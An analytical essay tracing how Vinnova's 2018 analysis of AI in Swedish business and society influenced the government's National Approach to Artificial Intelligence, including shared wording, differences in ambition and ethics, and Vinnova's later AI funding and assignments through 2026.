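# Vinnova's influence on Sweden's 2018 National Approach to Artificial Intelligence

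## What the government asked Vinnova to analyse, and what Vinnova found

The Swedish government published its first AI strategy, the National Approach to Artificial Intelligence (*Nationell inriktning för artificiell intelligens*), in May 2018. Vinnova, the country's innovation agency, had spent the preceding months analysing how well Swedish companies and public bodies used AI and what they could gain from it, as the government had ordered. It delivered an interim report in February 2018, which the strategy cites, and its final report came out in the same month as the strategy.

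### Vinnova and how Sweden steers its agencies

Vinnova's formal name is Verket för innovationssystem, the agency for innovation systems. According to Vinnova's *Artificial Intelligence in Swedish Business and Society* (2018), the English edition of the final report, it then had just over 200 employees under the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation. It invested about SEK 3 billion a year in innovation, mostly through calls for project proposals from companies, public bodies and other organisations. Under Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2009:1101) med instruktion för Verket för innovationssystem* (2018), its task is to promote sustainable growth by financing needs-driven research and the development of "innovation systems", meaning networks of public and private actors that produce, spread and use new knowledge. It also advises the government on innovation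 policy, so in its AI analysis it was advising the state on measures that it would help fund if the state adopted them.

A Swedish agency is legally separate from its ministry. The government takes its decisions collectively and may not tell an agency how to apply the law in a particular case, a ban known as the prohibition of ministerial rule. Government Offices of Sweden's *Public agencies and how they are governed* lists other ways the government steers agencies, including ordinances, the appointment of agency heads and a yearly appropriation direction (*regleringsbrev*) that sets out an agency's goals and money. In the direction for 2019, Regeringen's *Vinnovas regleringsbrev 2019* (*Regeringen* is Swedish for "the government"), the government allotted Vinnova's funds, set five dates for budget forecasts, asked for an account of jobs for people far from the labour market, and listed the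 agency's ongoing assignments in an appendix. The AI analysis was a government assignment (*regeringsuppdrag*), which is a formal order for one specific task, with money of its own or within the agency's existing budget.

It is unclear how much control this gives a ministry. *Does anyone govern* (2020), published by SNS, a Swedish research institute for business and policy, found that ministries fail to govern their agencies effectively. If that is right, an agency could also influence its ministry in a case like this one, where the ministry chose the questions but the agency had the staff and data to answer them.

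The government already had a policy that AI could fit into. In its 2011/12 session, parliament had decided that Sweden should be best in the world at using the opportunities of digitalisation. In 2017 the government based a digital strategy on that goal, *För ett hållbart digitaliserat Sverige* ("For a sustainably digitalised Sweden"), with five sub-goals: digital skills, security, innovation, leadership and infrastructure. AI had no sub-goal of its own, but the government mentioned it alongside automation, big data and the internet of things. For example, it noted that AI could make health care more productive and accurate, but that staff would need training to use it.

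### The commission of December 2017

On 21 December 2017 the government turned to AI specifically (Vinnova gives the date as the 22nd). The decision, Regeringen's *Uppdrag att genomföra en kartläggning och analys av hur väl artificiell intelligens* (2017), carries the name of the enterprise minister, Mikael Damberg. It placed the new task inside an assignment from March 2016, under which Vinnova ran collaborative projects to make Swedish industry more competitive through digitalisation. Vinnova was to do three things:

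- map and analyse the potential of AI and adjacent technologies, in industry in particular and in business and the public sector in general;
- map where Sweden stood, especially in the supply of skills through education and further training, but also in research and in public efforts to apply AI;
- analyse how far Sweden had come in making use of AI, and point out the bottlenecks.

For the part on research, Vinnova had to obtain the views of the Swedish Research Council, a state agency that mainly funds basic research. The interim report was due on 12 February 2018, 53 days after the decision, and the final report on 30 April, 130 days after the decision.

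The government gave competitiveness as its main reason for requesting the analysis. It said that AI might greatly benefit Swedish industry, and that the situation needed mapping because it was complex and kept changing. The government did not ask for policy proposals or mention a national strategy, ethics or risk, although the National Approach would stress the last two heavily. The decision does not specify a sum of money.

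### How Vinnova made the analysis

Vinnova wrote that it had to build on existing studies and data because time was limited. It reviewed earlier studies, collected statistics and indicators, asked experts for their assessments, and held one "interpretation seminar" with leading actors and experts. This was probably the workshop that Vinnova dates to 13 April 2018.

The analysis also used some new material. Early in 2018 Vinnova sent a survey to selected companies and followed up some of the answers with interviews. The consultancy Governo analysed the public sector. Teqmine, a Finnish company, supplied patent data and helped interpret it, and a group at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, counted research publications.

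Work of this kind can show where a country ranks, whether it is rising or falling, and what informed people believe the obstacles to be. It is much weaker at showing how widely organisations use AI, which was the question in the assignment's title. Vinnova conceded that it had not had time to form a comprehensive picture of AI in Swedish business. Its chapter on the potential in business consists of anonymous answers and quotations, and the agency explicitly said that the assessments there were not its own. Part of that chapter comes from the Strategic Innovation Programmes, which are collaborations between industry and research that Vinnova helps to finance. Their members have an obvious interest in more collaboration. The method also does not test whether any given policy would work, so the recommendations rest on judgement.

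The National Approach cites the interim report, which the ministry received in February. Vinnova counted its own AI projects on 28 March, held the workshop in mid-April and retrieved some of its publication data as late as 28 April, so none of this can have been in that report.

### Research, patents, skills and money

Vinnova's bleakest finding was that researchers in Sweden accounted for 0.6 percent of contributions to the 19 highest-ranked AI conferences in 2014–2017, and that the trend was downward. Vinnova looked at conferences because AI researchers publish much of their best work there. Americans took part in nearly half of all contributions and researchers from China in nearly a fifth. Singapore, Switzerland and Israel contributed many times more per head than Sweden. Among the countries Vinnova thought comparable, only Portugal did as badly.

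The 0.6 figure is only a rough measure. None of the 19 conferences is about robotics, where Sweden is relatively strong, and people who apply AI to medicine or self-driving vehicles often publish elsewhere. Vinnova itself called the results preliminary. Sweden did somewhat better in AI journals, with a good average citation rate. But a separate search for applied work showed that Sweden had been ahead of comparable countries around the turn of the century and now trailed most of them per head, despite an upturn at several universities in 2017. The broader judgement that Sweden had too little AI research and too little contact with leading researchers therefore looks sound.

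Sweden ranked 13th in the world for AI patents. About 0.8 percent of AI-related applications in 2012–2017 had an inventor in Sweden, down from 1.1 percent in 2006–2011. The telecoms company Ericsson dominated the Swedish total. In smart transport, an important field for a country with three global vehicle makers, the Swedish share fell from about two percent to one.

The results depend heavily on what counts as AI. Teqmine had searched the full text of applications for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network". This was a broad search, and according to the appendix, "advanced data analytics" might describe the results better than AI. OECD figures, which used a different definition, put Sweden second in Europe per head, behind Finland. The data hardly support a firmer conclusion than Vinnova's own, that Sweden seemed neither particularly weak nor particularly strong.

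Sweden started from a better position on skills. Specialists in information and communication technology made up 6.3 percent of employment in 2016, and among the countries compared only Finland had a higher share. But half of the companies that tried to hire such specialists had trouble filling the posts. No statistics existed for AI specialists, so Vinnova looked at this wider group instead, reasoning that a country with many well-trained engineers could retrain them in AI.

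Universities have little financial reason to offer short freestanding courses for people already in work. The state pays universities according to how many students register and how many credits they earn, and these courses tend to have low completion rates. This is one of the best-supported arguments in the analysis, since it explains how the problem arises and does not depend on a ranking.

Vinnova also added up who was paying for AI research and development:

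| Funder | AI-related funding | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish Research Council | about SEK 95 million, plus two large grants of SEK 24 and 23 million | decisions 2013–2017; large grants 2017–2022 |
| Vinnova | SEK 578 million, 288 projects | 2011 to March 2018 |
| Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research | about SEK 1 billion | allocated since 2012 |
| Knowledge Foundation | about SEK 1 billion, a rough estimate | about ten years |
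| Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation | SEK 1 billion, specifically for AI | ten years, announced November 2017 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the Research Council left out projects that merely apply known AI methods, while Vinnova searched its project descriptions for keywords. A larger problem is that the government had asked for a map of public efforts, and Vinnova's map leaves out the basic funding that universities receive directly from the state. Vinnova supposed that this funding paid for most Swedish AI research, but did not study how much of it went to AI.

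### Strengths, weaknesses and risks

Vinnova summarised its overall judgement in a table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. The strengths include a technology-friendly population, excellent IT networks, large international technology companies and a culture of cooperation. The weaknesses include difficulty recruiting AI specialists, unclear rules on who owns data, a fragmented municipal sector, and "few and unfocused" research initiatives. Another weakness appears in English as "lack of state control", which is misleading. The Swedish summary of 30 April, Vinnova's *Artificiell intelligens i svenskt näringsliv och samhälle* (2018), uses the phrase *brist på statlig styrning*, a lack of steering by the state, meaning that the government gave too little direction.

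Vinnova listed good access to data among Sweden's strengths, but also wrote that a lack of access was a crucial limit on AI in most areas. The answers from health care suggest how both can be true. Swedish hospitals hold large amounts of electronic records, but incompatible systems, privacy rules and the work of labelling images keep developers from using them.

Vinnova included a chapter on risks, although the government had not asked about them. The chapter covered job losses, privacy, data monopolies, immature systems and deliberate misuse, and Vinnova described knowledge of how to limit the harm as "extremely rudimentary". Vinnova expected no net loss of jobs but stressed the uncertainty of that forecast. It discussed ethics mostly as something that data rules should balance against AI developers' need for access to data.

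### The claim that growth could be twice as fast

In its summary, Vinnova wrote that most assessments point to a growth potential "twice as fast" with large use of AI as with low use, a stronger claim than the rest of the analysis can support. The chapter behind this claim presents two main sets of growth scenarios, both from consulting firms. McKinsey modelled nine digitally advanced European countries up to 2030, with different degrees of automation. Accenture, together with Frontier Economics, modelled twelve countries up to 2035. Vinnova reports a doubling only for Accenture's study.

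Accenture compared an economy that applies AI with one that does not. It treated AI as a new factor of production alongside capital and labour, which came close to assuming a large effect on growth. In the model, Sweden's economy grew about twice as fast with AI as without it, and labour productivity was almost 40 percent higher in 2035. That amounts to roughly 1.8 percent of extra productivity growth every year for nineteen years, which is a lot to expect from one technology.

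The summary changed "without AI" to "low use" and attributed to "most assessments" a result that Vinnova spells out for one model. The first change is more serious, because no country was going to do without AI altogether, whereas a government might fear low use and try to prevent it. Accenture's scenarios don't show what Sweden would lose by adopting AI a little later than its neighbours, or what a national strategy would add. Vinnova warned that putting numbers on the potential was "genuinely difficult". The doubling is a fair reason to take the subject seriously, but it is worth very little as a forecast or as a benefit to set against the cost of a policy.

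### What Vinnova recommended

The assignment went no further than bottlenecks, but Vinnova also recommended how to address them. It said Sweden needed a "targeted and powerful" national strategy, as several other countries already had, to make it a leading country in developing and applying AI for sustainable growth and social development. Vinnova said the strategy should cover most policy areas and agencies and come out of a broad and inclusive process. It also valued the process itself because companies, universities and public bodies would build knowledge and working relationships by taking part.

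It named seven areas to develop together, so that progress in each would reinforce the others:

- **Drivers:** incentives for companies and public bodies to become more efficient and develop new solutions with AI.
- **Cooperation:** joint work on research, data access and skills across sectors and value chains.
- **Education:** further and basic education for a continuous supply of AI skills, which would require a renewal of the education system.
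- **Research:** investment in excellence and in internationally leading environments.
- **Regulation:** rules on access to data, its integration and its ownership that promote innovation and safeguard privacy, ethics and security.
- **Infrastructure:** facilities for developing and testing AI applications and their security.
- **Labour market:** support for the mobility that AI would demand of workers.

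This is a broad programme with little ranking of priorities. Vinnova also thought it was difficult to say where Sweden was particularly well placed to apply AI, and listed six broad fields: industry, transport, cities, health, finance and security.

Vinnova set two priorities that the government should start on before any strategy existed. The first was further education in AI, designed in close dialogue with employers, because universities would not develop it fast enough on their own. The second was a set of internationally leading collaborative environments, where research, education and innovation would reach critical mass around advanced data and computing infrastructure. Vinnova said the state's effort should complement the Wallenberg programme and the other foundations, and fit in with existing innovation programmes, several of which were Vinnova's own. The evidence on how universities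 earn their money supports the first priority fairly directly. The second is plausible, given how small Swedish research groups were by international standards, but Vinnova was also recommending the kind of network it exists to build.

Vinnova also wanted better access to data for education, research and applied projects, with special agreements where several parties share the same data. It wanted public bodies to open their data, companies to be encouraged to do the same, and test beds to be developed around important datasets. For higher education, it proposed doctoral students and postdocs based in industry, basic computer science for students in many subjects, and posts that combine teaching with research, some of them shared between universities, institutes and companies. It also wanted universities to digitalise their teaching and administration, which the government could bring about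 by instructing them to do so or by earmarking money for it.

For individuals, Vinnova suggested that student finance should cover online courses, and that the government consider tax relief, incentive programmes or subsidies for people who pay for their own retraining. It also called for the public sector to be governed differently, because many public bodies had little incentive to try AI and even less to build systems that crossed the boundaries between agencies, municipalities and policy areas. Vinnova saw the greatest use for AI in meeting social and environmental goals in these shared systems.

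In its recommendations, Vinnova gave no cost estimates and seldom specified which ministry or agency should act. It set no timetable, but advised beginning with further education and the collaborative environments without waiting for a strategy.

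## What the 2018 strategy says, and how it compares with Vinnova's analysis

The government adopted the National Approach on 9 May 2018, nine days after Vinnova advised it not to wait for a strategy. The document gives only the year, but the government gives the full date in two later decisions, Regeringen's *Uppdrag om att etablera en kunskapsplattform för artificiell intelligens* (2018) and Regeringen's *Uppdrag om en kompetensutvecklingsinsats inom området artificiell intelligens*. The press release, Näringsdepartementet's *Färdriktning för artificiell intelligens beslutad* (*Näringsdepartementet* is the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation), announces that the government "has now decided", so the document was probably published on 9 May or soon after.

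### From February to May 2018

The ministry had Vinnova's interim report for 86 days before the government adopted the strategy, and it received other views in that time. On 19 March the National Innovation Council, which advises the government, held a meeting on AI with the government's chief digital officer, Åsa Zetterberg. According to the Government Offices of Sweden's article about the meeting, *Artificial intelligence will strengthen Sweden's welfare and competitiveness* (2018), Zetterberg asked for measures against the skills shortage and support for lifelong learning, and said that the development of algorithms raised questions of ethics and transparency.

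In April the EU's member states and Norway signed a declaration on working together on AI, according to a government memorandum published by Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament. On 25 April the European Commission presented its own plan. The Danish version of its press release, *Kunstig intelligens* (Europa-Kommissionen, 2018), lists three aims: more public and private investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework.

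Vinnova's final report came too late to have had much effect. It is 188 pages long, and because the government takes its decisions collectively, the text of the National Approach was probably close to finished by 30 April. Vinnova's advice to start before there was a strategy looks odd in hindsight. Either Vinnova did not know how close the government was to having one, or it did not expect the document to be the kind of strategy it had in mind.

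The government produced a more modest document than Vinnova wanted. Vinnova had called for a "targeted and powerful" strategy that covered most policy areas and agencies. The government called its document an *inriktning* (a direction) and wrote that it was meant to set an overall course and lay the foundation for future priorities. The European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, a series of country reports, counts it as Sweden's AI strategy but describes its purpose similarly.

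### The goal

In the English edition of the strategy, *National approach to artificial intelligence* (Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation, 2018), the government says it wants Sweden to be "a leader in harnessing the opportunities" that come from using AI. The purpose is to strengthen welfare and competitiveness. Vinnova had proposed that Sweden lead in both developing and applying AI, for sustainable growth and social development.

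The government therefore left development out of the goal, although it wrote elsewhere in the document that Sweden should attract people who research and develop AI. In the press release, the enterprise minister, Mikael Damberg, said that Sweden should lead in using AI. The release gave the example of Trelleborg, a municipality that used AI to process applications for income support.

A country can lead in using technology that others have developed, so the government's goal requires much less of Swedish research than Vinnova's does. It is also more realistic, given how little researchers in Sweden contributed to the leading AI conferences. But the government did not say how to judge whether Sweden had become a leader.

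Vinnova probably had little influence on the goal. Parliament's older goal for digitalisation was also about use, and the government wrote that its AI goal was closely linked to it. The government had also already paired welfare with competitiveness in the title of its article about the March meeting.

### The four areas

The government set out 15 assessments in four areas. Fourteen begin with "Sweden needs", and the other begins with Swedish universities. None gives a task to a particular ministry or agency, and in three the government calls only for Sweden to continue something it is already doing.

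In **education and training**, the government wanted universities to teach AI to enough people, above all through further education for professionals with a degree. It wanted non-technical programmes to include a strong AI component so that people could apply the technology broadly and responsibly. It also wanted a strong link between research, higher education and innovation, and said that managers and leaders, as well as technical experts, needed to understand AI.

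In **research**, the government saw a need for strong basic and applied research, strong relations with leading research environments abroad, and strong collaboration between researchers, business and the public sector. It also wanted civil and defence research to benefit from each other, for example in cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It mentioned the Wallenberg foundation's SEK 1 billion, which is the only statistic in the document. It left out Vinnova's low conference figures and criticism of Swedish research initiatives, and made only the general point, true of almost any country, that most of the world's leading AI research takes place abroad.

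In **innovation and use**, the government called for pilot projects, test beds and development environments in the private and public sectors. It wanted Sweden to keep working to prevent and manage risks and, because the home market is small, to form partnerships with other countries, especially in the EU. It described the public sector's data as almost unique in volume and high in quality, but Vinnova had listed failures in data quality and structure among Sweden's weaknesses.

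The five assessments in **framework and infrastructure** cover rules, standards, norms and ethical principles; Swedish and international standards that promote AI and prevent risks; continuous review of the need for digital infrastructure; the release of more data; and an active role in EU work. The government also called the supercomputers at Swedish universities an important resource for AI developers who need a lot of computing power.

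### Where the government names Vinnova

The government names Vinnova three times. It cites the interim report in two footnotes, and the third mention has no footnote.

A footnote in the Swedish original, Näringsdepartementet's *Nationell inriktning för artificiell intelligens* (2018), begins by saying that AI has no clear or generally accepted definition. The same sentence, word for word, opens the discussion of definitions in the Swedish edition of Vinnova's final report. The footnote then says that AI generally means "intelligence demonstrated by machines". Vinnova instead defined AI as a machine's ability to imitate intelligent human behaviour, and noted that this resembled a definition used by a Finnish ministry. The phrase "intelligence demonstrated by machines" does appear in the government's article about the March meeting. Vinnova may have used it in February and replaced it later,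 or the ministry may have added it to a sentence it took from Vinnova.

The other footnote supports a claim that AI could greatly increase economic growth. The government was more careful about this than Vinnova was in its final report. It attributed the claim to "some studies", whereas Vinnova wrote of "most assessments", and it did not repeat the prediction that growth could be twice as fast. It also said the benefits were potentially enormous but difficult to quantify.

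In its one mention of Vinnova without a footnote, the government wrote that, according to the agency, there was a particularly large short-term need for further AI education for people with a university degree. This is close to one of the two priorities in Vinnova's final report, and it is the only one of the three mentions that supports one of the government's 15 assessments. It is therefore the clearest sign in the text that Vinnova influenced what the government wanted to do.

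Searches for the interim report's title and registration number, 2017-05616, found no public copy, so this section uses the final report as an imperfect substitute. Material that the final report shares with the National Approach may well have been in the interim report in February. Where the two documents differ, the ministry may have changed what Vinnova wrote, or Vinnova may have changed it between February and April.

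### Sentences in common

The ministry also seems to have used Vinnova's text without citing it. The most striking case is a sentence about rules for data. In Vinnova's Swedish summary of 30 April, such rules *måste balansera fundamentala behov av integritetsskydd, etik, tillit och samhällsskydd med* (must balance fundamental needs for privacy, ethics, trust and the protection of society against) the access to data that AI developers need. The National Approach contains the same eleven words in the same order.

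Two other passages are similar but not identical. Vinnova wrote that more and more data exist in digital form, that some are created "by human hand" while sensors collect others automatically, and that making data usable often takes extensive work. The government made the same points in the same order and also used the phrase "by human hand". Both also wrote that Sweden's ability to realise the potential of AI and manage its risks would depend on how well different organisations applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

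Eleven identical words in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence. Most likely, an official reused the sentence from Vinnova's interim report or from a later draft that Vinnova showed the ministry. Vinnova could in principle have borrowed it from a draft of the National Approach instead, since Vinnova and the ministry were working on the same subject in the same months. But the ministry was certainly using Vinnova's work, because it cited the interim report twice.

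The copying shows that officials used Vinnova's text, but not that Vinnova changed their minds. The passages on data and GDPR are mostly background, and the government could have dropped them without altering any of its 15 assessments. Similar ideas are weaker evidence of influence than similar sentences, because almost anyone writing about AI policy in Europe in the spring of 2018 would have mentioned skills, research, data and GDPR, which began to apply that May. But different wording doesn't rule out influence, since Vinnova's staff could have persuaded the ministry in conversation.

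### Vinnova's seven areas and the government's four

Vinnova's seven areas overlap a good deal with the government's four:

| Vinnova's area | Place in the National Approach | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Innovation and use | Softened: the government wants to stimulate the use of AI, but proposes no new incentives |
| Cooperation | Spread over education, research, and innovation and use | Taken up, but no longer an area of its own |
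| Education | Education and training | Taken up, including further education; the call to renew the education system is gone |
| Research | Research | Softened: investment in research became a need for strong research |
| Regulation | Framework and infrastructure | Taken up and widened to ethical principles and standards; data ownership is gone |
| Infrastructure | Framework and infrastructure; test beds under innovation and use | Partly softened: the government will keep the need for digital infrastructure under review |
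| Labour market | None | Dropped as an area; only changing work tasks and lifelong learning remain |

The overlap is not strong evidence of influence. The 2017 digital strategy already had sub-goals for skills, innovation and infrastructure, so the government could have chosen most of the 2018 strategy's four areas without Vinnova. The main addition is research, which a national AI strategy would be expected to cover.

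The changes are more informative. Vinnova had asked for investment in excellence and in internationally leading environments in Sweden. The government asked for strong research at home and strong relations with leading environments abroad. Vinnova's version would cost money, whereas the government's is a general aim that anyone can agree with. Similarly, Vinnova wanted to develop infrastructure, and the government wanted to review it.

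Vinnova devoted one area of its analysis to helping workers move between jobs, and wrote that this would place heavy demands on leaders in companies, the public sector and politics. The government noted that AI would automate some tasks and create others, but did not assess what the labour market needed. This may be partly because employment policy belongs to another ministry, although higher education does too, and the government gave it a prominent place.

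The National Approach also left out Vinnova's argument that the government would have to steer public bodies differently to give them a reason to use AI. The government urged them to support AI by releasing data and building digital infrastructure, but did not explain why they would start doing so. This omission is serious because, if Vinnova was right about the incentives, encouragement alone would achieve little.

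### Sustainable AI and ethics

All four areas share a theme that the government called *sustainable AI*, meaning that AI applications should be ethical, safe, secure, reliable and transparent. (The Swedish text uses one word, *säkra*, for both "safe" and "secure".) The government considered this especially important for critical systems and for systems that affect the physical world, such as self-driving vehicles and AI in health care. It wrote that ethics and safety "cannot be an afterthought" and that developers must include them from the early design stage.

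The government uses the term somewhat loosely. Its definition of a sustainable application already includes being ethical and safe, but elsewhere it lists sustainability as a separate quality, asking for AI that is "ethical, safe, secure and sustainable". It also does not explain how a developer could show that a system meets the standard, or who would check.

Still, the government gave ethics a larger role than Vinnova did. It warned that biased data and a lack of transparency could lead to discrimination and a loss of trust, and said that algorithms must be transparent and comprehensible. It also said that automated decisions by public agencies raise questions about the rule of law, and mentioned the dilemma of a self-driving car that must choose between two accidents. The government hoped that Sweden could take an international lead in the ethical use of AI.

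The sixth chapter of Vinnova's final report, on challenges for society, has sections on jobs (the longest), the abuse of AI and regulation, but none on ethics. The section on abuse draws on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, to explain how AI could make attacks cheaper and create new kinds of attack. It discusses threats to digital, physical and political security, which partly overlap with the government's warnings about cyberattacks and disinformation. The chapter does not discuss discrimination or call for people to be able to understand an algorithm's decisions.

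Vinnova came closest to treating ethics as part of design when it proposed that regulators work directly with the researchers and companies developing new AI applications. This might reveal ethical problems early, but Vinnova mainly wanted regulators to understand what innovators need. The government did not take up the proposal.

The sentence that the ministry seems to have taken from Vinnova is hard to reconcile with the idea of sustainable AI. Sustainable AI makes ethics a requirement for every application, so a developer has to meet it however much data that rules out. The sentence instead treats ethics as one need to balance against access to data, so a regulator may sometimes accept a lower ethical standard. The government included both positions and did not say which should prevail when they conflict.

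In *Values, Benefits, Considerations and Risks of AI in Government*, Toll, Lindgren and colleagues (2020) analysed ten Swedish policy documents from 2017 and 2018, including Vinnova's final report and the National Approach. They identified 522 statements about AI and sorted each by the public value it concerned: efficiency, service, professionalism (lawful and accountable administration) or engagement (democracy and participation). They also classed each statement as a benefit, a risk or a "consideration", something public bodies should think about carefully.

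Toll and colleagues counted 281 benefits, 190 considerations and 50 risks. Of the 157 statements about efficiency, 150 described benefits and one described a risk. Considerations were mostly about professionalism, including legality, skills and infrastructure. Only 39 statements concerned engagement, although the government had named citizen participation as a benefit of digitalisation in its 2017 strategy. They concluded that the documents were probably too optimistic, and suggested that this was because the documents were meant to encourage the use of AI.

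These totals don't show whether the government cared more about ethics than Vinnova did, because the study does not break them down by document. They probably reflect Vinnova's views far more than the government's, since Vinnova's report makes up 188 of the 422 pages and the National Approach only 12. The tables of examples for the four values are a little more helpful. In them, Toll and colleagues quote nine risks and attribute five to the National Approach. One of the five, about deliberate data manipulation, is not in that document and closely matches a line in Vinnova's chapter on challenges. Even four out of nine is a lot for such a short text, which fits the impression that the government devoted a larger share of its text to risk than the others did. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the quotations as illustrations.

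The government had other sources for its ethical emphasis. Zetterberg had raised ethics and transparency in an article in March, and the European Commission had made an ethical and legal framework one of its three aims two weeks before the government adopted the National Approach. Zetterberg's article is the more likely influence on the idea of sustainable AI, since it came early enough for officials to build a theme around it. The Commission's plan may have done little more than confirm a choice they had already made.

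## What Vinnova was assigned and funded after 2018

The National Approach assigned no tasks to agencies and had no budget of its own, so any action depended on later decisions. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a survey and interviews from 2024, found that Sweden had carried out its AI policies mainly through Vinnova. It also found that Swedish agencies often worked on AI without an explicit link to a larger strategy.

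After the National Approach, the government gave some AI assignments to Vinnova and others to universities and other agencies. Vinnova also chose to spend part of its yearly appropriation on AI without a government assignment.

### Government assignments before 2023

When the government wrote in the 2018 National Approach that Sweden needed test beds, some of that work was already under way. In May 2017, it had told Vinnova to set up a national function to coordinate test and demonstration facilities (*Uppdrag att etablera en funktion för Testbädd Sverige*, 2017).

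The later assignments came mostly from the government's "collaboration programmes" for 2019–2022, one of which dealt with the digital transformation of business. Needs identified in that programme led to the government's *Uppdrag att kartlägga behov av utvecklingsinsatser för datadelning*, which assigned Vinnova to map what companies needed in order to share data and which test environments existed. The money came through Kammarkollegiet, an agency that handles payments for the state, and was separate from Vinnova's own appropriation.

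A more important assignment followed on 7 January 2021, when the government asked Vinnova, the Agency for Digital Government (DIGG), the Post and Telecom Authority and the Swedish Research Council to design a programme for Sweden's digital transformation. Vinnova was to coordinate the work, which was due by 15 May. The decision, the Swedish Government's *Uppdrag att föreslå utformning av ett strategiskt program* (2021), specifies no sum. It mentions the National Approach for its points about pilot projects, test beds and strong research, but only in a long list of strategies on subjects that included the circular economy and cybersecurity. It gives more space to the collaboration programme and to a joint research programme with the vehicle industry, which it presents as an example to follow.

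In September 2021 the government also assigned Vinnova to help carry out Sweden's EU-supported recovery plan, including a data-driven innovation programme that covered AI. The government later cancelled the assignment, according to its *Upphörande av uppdraget att delta i genomförandet av Sveriges återhämtningsplan*.

### Advanced Digitalisation

The four agencies concluded that Sweden's digital efforts had been reactive, small and fragmented. They proposed several programmes, including Advanced Digitalisation (*Avancerad digitalisering*), which started in 2021. Vinnova runs it with ABB, Ericsson, Saab and the industry association Teknikföretagen, and companies are expected to match the state's money. By March 2023 the programme had held nine calls and funded 76 projects.

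On 30 March 2023 the government ordered Vinnova to expand the programme and to spend at least SEK 300 million that year. It expected Vinnova to spend at least SEK 500 million "for the period 2024–2027". The Swedish evaluation in *A Comparison of AI Policies and Programmes* (Burden, Stenberg and colleagues, 2023), by two researchers at the state-owned research institute RISE, describes the assignment as "within budget" in one place and as an additional SEK 800 million for Vinnova in another.

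The Swedish Government's decision, *Uppdrag att öka insatserna inom innovations- och forskningsprogrammet Avancerad digitalisering* (2023), supports the first description. The government charged the cost to Vinnova's ordinary research and development appropriation and provided no separate money, so it was telling Vinnova what to prioritise. Parliament may have set that appropriation with the programme in mind, but the decision does not indicate this.

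The figure of SEK 800 million is also too low. Vinnova wrote in *230 million for future digital solutions for industry* (2023) that it would invest at least SEK 2.3 billion through 2027. That is SEK 300 million for 2023 plus four years at SEK 500 million, so the SEK 500 million must be a yearly amount. Burden and colleagues evidently read it as the total for all four years, which the wording of the decision allows. With matching money from companies, the programme comes to at least SEK 4.6 billion.

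This is by far the largest sum in any assignment to Vinnova that bears on AI, but AI is only one of the fields the government named, alongside quantum technology, semiconductors, robotics and several others. The OECD puts the programme's calls specifically for AI at about SEK 350 million. The government did not mention the National Approach. It justified the expansion by citing competitiveness, the climate transition and the growing importance of technology to security policy. A new government was in office by then, and it may have had little wish to cite its predecessor's strategy.

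The government requires Vinnova to evaluate the whole assignment by 31 March 2028, if possible by comparing the results with what would have happened without it. The National Approach contains no such requirement.

### Vinnova's tasks in the 2026 action plan

The Swedish Government continued the Advanced Digitalisation programme in its *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, which accompanies the 2026 AI strategy. Vinnova is to spend at least SEK 570 million on the programme in 2026, partly on industrial uses of AI. This is SEK 70 million more than the yearly minimum from 2023.

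It is unclear how much of the SEK 570 million is new money. The action plan traces the task to two of Vinnova's yearly directions. One, the Swedish Government's *Ändring av regleringsbrev för budgetåret 2025 avseende Verket för innovationssystem* (2025), attributes a group of Vinnova's tasks to the government's 2024 research bill, which increased research funding generally. The government adopted the other, for 2026, on 18 December 2025.

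The action plan lists three other tasks or sums for Vinnova:

- **Excellence clusters:** Vinnova is to fund joint research and innovation in strategic technologies, including AI and autonomous systems. It must also publish a yearly account of Sweden's position in these technologies and draw up roadmaps for them.
- **Mimer:** Parliament increased the appropriations of Vinnova and the Swedish Research Council to cover part of Sweden's share of this "AI factory" at Linköping University, which will give companies and researchers access to computing power. This is clearly new money, but the action plan gives no amount.
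- **6G:** Vinnova and the Research Council are to strengthen research on the next generation of wireless networks.

The yearly account resembles the one-off analysis that Vinnova made in a hurry in 2018. A regular series would make it much easier to tell whether Sweden's position is improving or worsening. The action plan also reserves at least SEK 100 million a year for AI, but this money belongs to a separate cluster programme under the Research Council, not to Vinnova.

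### What Vinnova chose to fund

Vinnova had begun to spend more on AI well before 2023. In its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2018*, the agency referred to its April analysis and wrote that it had "therefore" decided to invest further. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, but only on Vinnova's own decisions.

The best-known result is AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, originally called AI Innovation of Sweden. Peter Eriksson, the minister for digital development, launched the plan for it in Gothenburg on 16 May 2018, a week after the government adopted the National Approach. AI Sweden's *Sweden will create a leading international environment for collaboration on AI* (2018) describes a place where companies, researchers and public bodies would share data and work on joint projects. This is close to Vinnova's second priority, internationally leading collaborative environments.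 But the nine founding organisations, which included Volvo Cars, AstraZeneca and Chalmers University of Technology, can hardly have agreed on a joint centre in the sixteen days after Vinnova's final report. More likely, they and Vinnova had been discussing similar ideas for some time.

The government's part in the funding is less clear. AI Sweden's *Vinnova allocates funding to AI Innovation of Sweden* (2018) presents the first grant as following "the government's decision in May", which could mean the National Approach or a decision about the centre itself. Burden and colleagues list the centre separately from the government's assignments, and the money came from Vinnova. The grants are therefore best treated as Vinnova's own decisions, made with strong political encouragement.

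The centre opened in February 2019 with more than 40 partners. Vinnova later committed SEK 100 million for 2020–2024 (Vinnova, *AI Sweden*). Burden and colleagues put Vinnova's total support at about SEK 150 million from 2018 to the end of 2024. This includes basic funding, for example for regional offices, and money for specific projects, such as work on language technology. The centre also gets money from its partners, and the region of Västra Götaland pays SEK 7 million a year for the Gothenburg office.

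Vinnova also funded "data labs", which prepare and share data for a particular field. It approved eight in May 2019, including one for the Swedish language and one for space data. It approved another eight that December, with SEK 27 million over two years, according to AI Sweden's *Eight new data labs will accelerate the development of AI* (2019). Burden and colleagues call the data labs government assignments, but AI Sweden and Vinnova both describe them as Vinnova's investments. The data labs closely match Vinnova's own advice to build test beds around important datasets.

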